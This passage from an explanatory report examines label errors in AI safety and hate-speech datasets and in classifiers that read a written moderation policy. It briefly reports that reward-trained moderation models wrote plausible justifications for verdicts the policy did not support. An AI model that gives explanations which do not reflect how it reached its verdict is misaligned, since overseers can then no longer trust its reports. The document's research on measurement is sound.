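The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose comments for a larger review. The model classified every comment three times under the dataset's guidelines, and its majority label differed from the recorded label on 313 usable comments. Three annotators relabelled these independently and blind. Their majority vote changed 201 labels, 137 of them to "hate speech". Only 107 of the changes were unanimous, so requiring unanimity would have almost halved the number of errors found.

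In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels in benchmarks for AI safety classifiers, using a system of the same name. The system looks up relevant passages of a written policy and has one copy of a language model argue that a chatbot's response is unsafe, another defend the response, and a third give a verdict. People reviewed items where the verdict differed from the benchmark's label, and changed the label only if three auditors all accepted the system's reasoning. They changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in a sample from BeaverTails and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in a sample from ToxicChat.

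A third team built a classifier that explains its verdicts and tested it on HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech". The classifier disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and considered 335 of the labels problematic (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*). Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. The team acknowledges that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements. The line between "offensive" and "hate speech" is especially hard to draw.

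### Plain errors and labels that followed another policy

The figures of 14.67% and 14.44% are the shares of labels that were changed, not error rates. Suleymanov and colleagues call the problem "label noise", but they explain that a changed label does not mean the benchmark was wrong. They judged every item by policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, while the benchmarks' annotators had followed other rules.

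The difference is clearest in ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot. Its labels record whether a user's message was toxic or an attempt to trick the chatbot into misbehaving. The auditors judged the chatbot's response instead, so their label can differ from the original and both can be correct. In several cases the response was missing, and the auditors marked the item safe even if the user's message was toxic.

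Some of the changes to BeaverTails seem to correct plain errors. Its annotators were supposed to judge whether the response made a question harmless, yet they had marked as unsafe a factual description of the foxglove plant that warned it can be poisonous, and a response that declined to call a politician's voters a cult. However, Suleymanov and colleagues attribute most of the changes to differences in what the labels describe and which harms they cover, and they don't give separate counts.

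Even a label change that all the auditors agree on can be doubtful. A user asked how to find workshops in Los Angeles that break up stolen cars. The chatbot, as the paper quotes it, suggested contacting the police and the motor vehicle department, and asking at scrapyards and towing companies. The auditors changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe" because the answer gave practical guidance for finding the workshops. But someone whose car had been stolen might need the same answer. The auditors were also assessing CourtGuard's argument for changing the label, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had reviewed the exchange blind.

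An audit form could keep these cases apart by offering more than "right" and "wrong":

- **Wrong under the dataset's own policy.** This is an error, and anyone using the dataset should correct it.
- **Right under that policy but wrong under the company's.** The company should relabel the item for its own use, but should not count it as an error in the dataset.
- **Impossible to judge.** The reviewer needs more context or a clearer rule, and a forced verdict would only add another unreliable label.

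### Checking only the labels that a model disputes

Reviewing only the labels that differ from a model's predictions is efficient, because wrong labels are much more common among them. But scoring the same model on the corrected labels unfairly favours it. Every correction turns one of the model's apparent mistakes into a correct answer. Reviewers never check the wrong labels that match its predictions, so those predictions still count as correct.

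In the HateXplain review, the classifier agreed with 1,325 of the 1,922 labels, or 69%. Deleting 335 of the posts where it disagreed with the label raises agreement to 1,325 of 1,587, or 83%. Deleting any other 335 of those posts would raise it by the same amount. Eilertsen and colleagues report that average accuracy over several training runs rose from 69.6% to 81.4% and F1 from .682 to .796. They suggest that the model may be better than the standard test indicates. That may be true, but the only evidence for it is the two researchers' judgement of the 335 labels, not the higher score.

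CourtGuard's audit of benchmark labels moved its two-round version ahead of a rival method in which copies of the Llama model vote. Across eight benchmarks with 1,785 items in total, CourtGuard rose from 1,527 correct answers to 1,619, and the rival rose from 1,529 to 1,593. On BeaverTails alone, CourtGuard rose from 75% to 89% and the WildGuard classifier from 80% to 89%. The new labels may well be better than the old ones, but the auditors did not look for items on which CourtGuard had agreed with a wrong label and a rival had not.

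Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their selective review may favour GPT-4o. All 201 changes altered the label to match the model's answer, so its accuracy should have risen from 80% to about 93%. The reported figure is 88%, which suggests that the model gave different answers when the team repeated the test.

Reviewing only the labels that a model disputes cannot give an overall error rate, because some of the labels it accepts may also be wrong. The remedy, as with violations that nobody flags or reports, is to check a random sample of the accepted labels too. Suppose a model disputes 200 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers find that 100 of these are wrong. They also check a random 100 of the 800 undisputed labels and find three errors. At that rate, about 24 of the 800 are wrong, which brings the estimated total to 124 errors, or 12.4% of all the labels.

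The first German recheck gives a little evidence of this kind. GPT-4o, which had not been used to choose the 91 comments, agreed with the four annotators on all 51 where they were unanimous, including the five with wrong labels. This is encouraging for using models to detect clear errors, although five is a very small number.

### Letting a language model correct the labels

Letting the model change the labels itself would take even less human work. If Weber and colleagues had accepted all 313 of GPT-4o's objections in the German review, they would have corrected 201 labels and introduced 112 errors, judging by the annotators' majority. The dataset would have improved overall, but every label would match GPT-4o's answer. GPT-4o would therefore score 100% on it, and the dataset could no longer be used to find its mistakes.

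When a system disagrees with the labels, it can also be wrong more often than they are. The one-round version of CourtGuard disagreed with the labels in the eight benchmarks on 262 items, and the audit added only 96 to its number of correct answers. The auditors therefore seem to have rejected most of its objections, though they required unanimity.

Models are sometimes involved at every stage. In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) set out to clean the training data for a classifier of harmful videos. The dataset, SafeWatch, has about two million videos, most of them labelled by a group of AI models without a full human check. The team checked a random sample and found several wrong labels.

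To filter the public part of the dataset, Nahin and colleagues first trained a model on it. They then calculated whether learning from each training video would reduce or increase the model's penalty on a separate set of validation videos. They kept a video only if it helped on average with validation videos of the same category and did no harm across the whole validation set. About 48,000 videos remained. They describe this as 2.4% of the original dataset, but it is roughly 40% of the approximately 121,000 public videos they filtered.

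The team acknowledges that the filter relies on accurate validation labels. If those labels contained the same misreading as the training labels, wrongly labelled videos would appear helpful and correctly labelled ones harmful. Another model then wrote step-by-step reasoning for each remaining video, working from the recorded answer. This is useful when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, the new classifier learns from a plausible argument for the mistake.

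A company can avoid this circularity by using verdicts that do not depend on the model. Experts can relabel a random sample of both the changed and the unchanged items, and the company can ensure that the model plays no part in labelling the test set. Using one model to find errors and a different one as the classifier is also safer, although even models from different companies can share the same misreading.

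### One wrong entry and 215 appeals

Users also find wrong labels when a platform removes something it should have left alone. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's systems removed it sixteen months later.

The Oversight Board's 2022 decision on the case traces the removal to an image-matching bank. Such a bank stores images that reviewers have found to violate policy, and the system automatically acts on any post that contains a match. Someone had added the cartoon by mistake, and that single wrong label led the system to remove every copy it found.

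Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 98% won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but Meta did not connect the appeals to the bank entry that was causing the mistakes. The cartoon stayed in the bank, and the system kept deleting other copies until the Oversight Board took up the case.

The Board recommended that Meta reassess images in its banks when many users appeal and many of the appeals succeed. A simple rule that suspends an entry if at least five of its first ten appeals succeed would have caught this wrong entry early. The rule is almost certain to suspend an entry when 98% of appeals succeed, but if the entry is correct and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals, the chance of suspension is only about one in 16,000.

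If a platform restores a post on appeal but leaves the old label in its training data, the next classifier will learn the mistake. Each label therefore needs a link to any later decision about the post. A successful appeal is also a reason to check similar posts, since the same reviewer, rule or entry in a matching database may have mislabelled them.

Appeals can't replace an audit, however. Many people never appeal, and the reviewer who hears an appeal may repeat the original misreading. In the Colombian case, a reviewer rejected the appeal of the user whose post later reached the Board. Appeals against removals also correct only wrongful removals, so a company that relied on them alone to correct its labels would fix wrong "violates" labels but leave missed violations in the data as examples of acceptable content.

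## Classifiers that read the written policy

A platform that corrects its labels still has to retrain every classifier that learned from the old ones. Classifiers that read the policy could make most of that work unnecessary. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier never receives the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the items labelled unsafe have in common, so if reviewers overlook the exception for condemning slurs, the classifier can't learn that it exists. A classifier that reads the policy can find the exception there. When the policy changes, the platform edits a document instead of collecting a new training set, and a small forum with no labelled posts can enforce a rule it has just written. If this works, wrong training labels will be a problem only for older systems.

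In *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the idea at LinkedIn. They split a policy on commercial spam into 17 themes, such as cryptocurrency and human body parts, and turned each theme into a yes-or-no question. Their model received a question together with the post, and a separate program combined the answers. To simulate a change of policy, they trained the model on some themes and tested it on others. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged posts were real violations, the model caught 34% of violations and an ordinary classifier caught 11%. When the training data covered every theme, the model caught 48% and the classifier 41%. The questions helped most on themes without labels, although the model apparently still did better with labels.

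### How gpt-oss-safeguard judges an item

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two openly available language models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer gives either model a policy and an item to classify, such as a post, a prompt or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict, such as 0 or 1.

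OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short borderline examples with their correct labels. The guide compares this to combining a policy document with training examples. If an example's label is wrong, the model receives that mistake with every item it judges.

Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) work best, though the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Meta's policy is far longer than that, so somebody would have to condense or divide it, and a shortened rule may not lead to the same verdicts as the original.

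These classifiers learned to apply a policy partly from labels. OpenAI first developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares several models. The first column of results gives the share of items on which a model matched the expert labels under every policy in the prompt, and the other two give F1 scores on public test sets.

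| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A score of 46.3% is compatible with high accuracy on each policy. If the prompt contained ten policies, a model that was right about each one 92.6% of the time, independently, would get all ten right on only 46% of items. Errors in the expert labels would compound in the same way. If each of the ten labels were correct 98% of the time, a perfect model would score 82%.

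OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still perform better, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. The company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they select. If a small classifier misses a tenth of the violations, the whole system's recall cannot exceed 90%, however well the larger model applies the policy.

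### Training on policies that contradict one another

A language model can make little use of the policy it is given, because it already has a general idea of what counts as hateful, and on most posts that idea leads to the same label as the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training data so that relying on this general idea would fail.

Suppose the post "Women are useless drivers" appears twice in the training data, once with a policy that bans demeaning stereotypes and the label "violates", and once with a policy that bans only calls for violence and the label "does not violate". A model that ignored the policy would have to give the post the same score both times. The best such score is 0.5, which gives an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that used the policy could bring the penalty close to zero.

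For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects it also made three to five versions of each policy with small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. The small changes matter because a model could handle the five main policies by learning only how strict to be, regardless of which groups each one protects. The labels came from binocular labelling, the team's method of comparing verdicts under two wordings of a policy.

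The team used this data to fine-tune Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and tested it on posts and policies that were not in the training data. The table compares its F1 score, in per cent, with that of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal test | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 84 | 84 |
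| Toxic speech, internal test | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content, internal test | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm, internal test | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment, internal test | 73 | 30 |

The internal tests used labels made with the researchers' own method. This favours CoPE over GPT-4o because only CoPE was trained on such labels, just as labels from a platform's reviewers favour a classifier trained on their work. On harassment, GPT-4o flagged only 17% of the posts labelled as violations, but every post it flagged had that label. GPT-4o may have applied the policies too narrowly, or the researchers may have applied them too broadly when labelling. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether CoPE's own lower score on harassment came from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject.

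On Ethos, whose labels came from elsewhere, CoPE only matched GPT-4o, and two classifiers with fixed policies scored 83 and 82. Matching GPT-4o is still a good result for such a small model, but the Ethos scores are much weaker evidence that reading the policy improves accuracy. The two lead researchers also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because they work for Zentropi, whose business is this kind of labelling.

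In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a policy-reading classifier for AI conversations on many more policies. They combined about 5,000 rules into 40,000 policies, had language models write a conversation for each, and used GPT-4o to label the conversations one rule at a time. Three people checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with the labels at a kappa of .85, which means they disagreed with about one in 13 labels.

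Half of the examples in the first stage of DynaGuard's training came from four public datasets, including BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Its developers added policies such as "Do not print harmful content" to these examples and changed the label "harmful" to "violated". The original annotators had followed different, longer instructions, so a model trained on these examples may learn to read "harmful" as they did, even where another reading of the new policy would be more natural.

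### The same image under a different policy

If a model uses the policy, its verdict should change when only the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 2,000 questions about 265 images. Nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and violates others. A policy for medical education, for example, may allow nudity that a policy for families forbids.

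One of their measures pairs two questions about the same image, one with a policy that allows the image and the other with a policy that blocks it. A model gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. A model that blocked every image of nudity would get half the verdicts right in such pairs but score zero. The table gives average F1 and pair scores, both out of 100.

| Model | F1 | Pair score |
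|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised classifier | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never gets both halves of a pair right. It seems to flag risky images largely regardless of what the policy allows.

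PolicyShiftGuard-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the team trained on about 6,800 labelled examples, including matched pairs. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong answer, training applied a second one to each pair:

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₀)),

where s₁ is the model's score for "violates" under the policy that blocks the image, s₀ is its score under the policy that allows it, and m is the smallest acceptable difference. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m. Without this term, F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9.

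Half of the benchmark uses policies of the kind PolicyShiftGuard was trained on, and the other half uses new ones. The model's accuracy was 86.3% on the first half and 69.9% on the second. For privacy rules, it fell from 90.6% to 15.3%, although Gemini 3 Flash got 92% of the new privacy questions right. Random guessing would give 50%, so PolicyShiftGuard was probably applying something it had learned from the old privacy rules. The labels a model learned from can still affect its verdicts when it is given a new policy.

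The benchmark's labels came from a version of the feature method that Balagopalan and colleagues tested on people. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote decided each fact, and a program applied the policy to those facts. These labels follow the policy's wording by design, but one wrong fact can produce wrong labels under several policies.

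People who answered the questions without seeing the labels matched the labels 88% of the time on the familiar policies and 90% on the new ones. In a separate audit, people who did see the labels accepted 95% of the items, though seeing the label may have made them more willing to accept it. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, a perfect model would match about 95% of the labels but match both labels in only about 90% of the pairs.

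### Written rules and worked examples on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's policy and tested them on real posts. They supplied the policy in three parts: short definitions of the labels (242 words), the principles behind the policy (1,574 words) and detailed rules and exceptions (1,198 words). The detailed rules helped, as described earlier. Adding the principles to the definitions also helped, especially for the Qwen models.

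The best model's F1 of .60, compared with .22 for Bluesky's own system, seems to come from the smaller version of the random sample, which has 24 unsafe posts. The counts in the table are based on that assumption. "Written rules" means the whole policy, and "worked examples" means typical past decisions and some safe posts.

| System | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
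| Gemini 3.5, written rules | 16 | 13 | .60 |
| Gemini 3.5, worked examples | 16 | 14 | .59 |
| Gemma 4, written rules | 16 | 22 | .52 |
| Gemma 4, worked examples | 22 | 48 | .47 |
| GPT-5.6, written rules | 14 | 31 | .41 |
| GPT-5.6, worked examples | 21 | 56 | .42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | .22 |

Gemini's results with rules and with examples differed by a single post. For the other two models, the examples mostly changed the balance of errors: the models caught more unsafe posts but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. A platform that sends flagged posts to human reviewers might prefer this trade-off.

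The examples make the models slower and more expensive to run, because their images have to be processed again for every post. Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute with the written rules and about 10 with the examples, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much with the examples. The examples also come from Bluesky's past decisions, so some of their labels were probably wrong.

Specialised safety models did badly on the same posts. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms in AI conversations, caught 10 of the 24 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 104 harmless ones. When given Bluesky's policy instead of its own list, it caught 12 and wrongly flagged 62. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from, caught 20 and wrongly flagged 46. Training on one set of labelled categories had apparently made Llama Guard 4 worse at following any other.

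But a fixed list does not explain every failure. Mistral's Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept different policies, caught 23 of the 24 unsafe posts but wrongly flagged about 315 harmless ones, almost a third of the sample. The corresponding general-purpose Mistral model caught 21 and wrongly flagged 75. A platform would need labelled posts from its own service to discover this difference.

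### Training with a few hundred labels

Liu and colleagues at Meta studied how many labels it takes to train a model that receives the policy with each item. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the labelled answer more likely. In the reinforcement learning they tested, the model writes its reasoning and a verdict several times for each item, and a program rewards the attempts whose verdict matches the label.

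Suppose the model judges a post eight times and six of those attempts match the label. If a match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch earns 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 0.58 for each matching attempt and −1.73 for each of the other two. Training then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If the label is wrong and six of the eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets −0.58 and each mistaken one gets 1.73.

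On three real moderation tasks, reinforcement learning with a few hundred labels often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning with tens of thousands. For one task, 200 labels were enough. Needing so few is a large advantage because Meta's experts produce labels slowly, but the method takes more computing power. On one task, raising the attempts per item from eight to 64 improved the model's score from .17 to .65. Each label also has more influence, since one wrong label in 200 is as large a share as 250 in 50,000.

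Rewarding only the final verdict damaged the explanations. During training they shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. Measured factual errors became rarer, mainly because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong. When the team fine-tuned the model on worked examples of reasoning first, the explanations kept their structure, but the model began to write plausible arguments for the labelled verdict that the policy did not support. An explanation that cites a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model applied that rule to reach its verdict.

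The researchers reduced the problem by also rewarding explanations of a suitable length and having another model grade the reasoning against a rubric. For one model, F1 rose from .49 to .61, though the confidence intervals (.41 to .58 and .51 to .71) overlap. Someone still has to define good reasoning in the rubric.

Reasoning also makes a model's scores harder to use. The model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so the score is close to 0 or 1 even on difficult items, and moving the threshold changes little. The team therefore had the model make a first decision, answer some factual questions about the item and then decide again. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

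### What labels are still needed for

These results support part of the case for policy-reading classifiers. A platform no longer needs thousands of training labels for every rule, and it can change a rule in minutes. A developer still needs some labelled data to train the model, but can train it once for many platforms.

The high cost of running models that read the policy may bring back classifiers trained on labels for individual rules. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn each rule into invented conversations and a scoring rubric. A panel of models then scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a small classifier learned from the average scores without ever receiving the policy. On four sets of conversations annotated by people, its scores were on average closer to the annotators' than those of policy-reading models, and it ran 5 to 100 times faster.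 *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes another classifier that works without the policy text. If the models on a panel like *PAM*'s misread a rule in the same way, the small classifier will learn their mistake, just as it would have learned a mistake shared by human reviewers.

A platform also needs labels to test whether a policy-reading classifier works. A few hundred labelled violations of the rule are enough to estimate the classifier's recall fairly closely. That is far fewer than a training set would need, but the labels have to be more accurate. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points takes almost 5,000 posts labelled harmless. If 1% of those were violations that reviewers had missed, and the classifier caught 90% of them, its measured false positive rate would be nearly three times the true one.

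Setting the threshold requires labels too. Mullick and colleagues could fix precision at 95% only because they knew which posts were violations, and Liu and colleagues chose their thresholds on a labelled validation set. A developer can instead prompt gpt-oss-safeguard to report whether its confidence is high, but still needs labelled items to find out how often its "high confidence" verdicts are right. A developer who makes the policy stricter also needs labels to measure how many more violations the new wording catches and how many more harmless posts it removes.

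OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through the model to find definitions that are too broad. This works only if the person reviewing the model's verdicts knows what they should have been. When a policy writer decides that a rule was never meant to cover a flagged post, that decision is an expert label, even if nobody records it as one.

### Following the text and missing the intent

Chakrabarti and colleagues aimed for a model that follows a policy's plain meaning, but such a model will also apply the policy's mistakes. Under the rewritten hate speech rule discussed earlier, CoPE would probably flag the sarcastic "Charming" post about the man on the bus. An ordinary classifier trained on experts' labels might get that post right if the experts had labelled similar posts by the rule's purpose, because their labels would then contain information that the written policy lacks.

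Giving the model the policy's rationale as well as its rules might help. Meta's rationale for its hate speech policy would have supplied the exceptions that moderators overlooked in the post about Arabic slurs. But a rationale would not have settled the Sri Lankan request for medicines, because no model could have found Meta's decision in the policy text beforehand.

A classifier that reads the written policy makes gaps in that policy much easier to close once someone notices them. Instagram's 2020 guidelines had no exception for breast cancer awareness, so a classifier that followed them exactly would have removed the Brazilian campaign post and cited the correct rule. Adding one sentence to the guidelines could have corrected its verdict on every similar post, with no retraining. The missing exception actually came to light because a user complained. Experts could have found it earlier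 by labelling a few awareness posts by the rule's purpose and comparing those labels with the classifier's verdicts.
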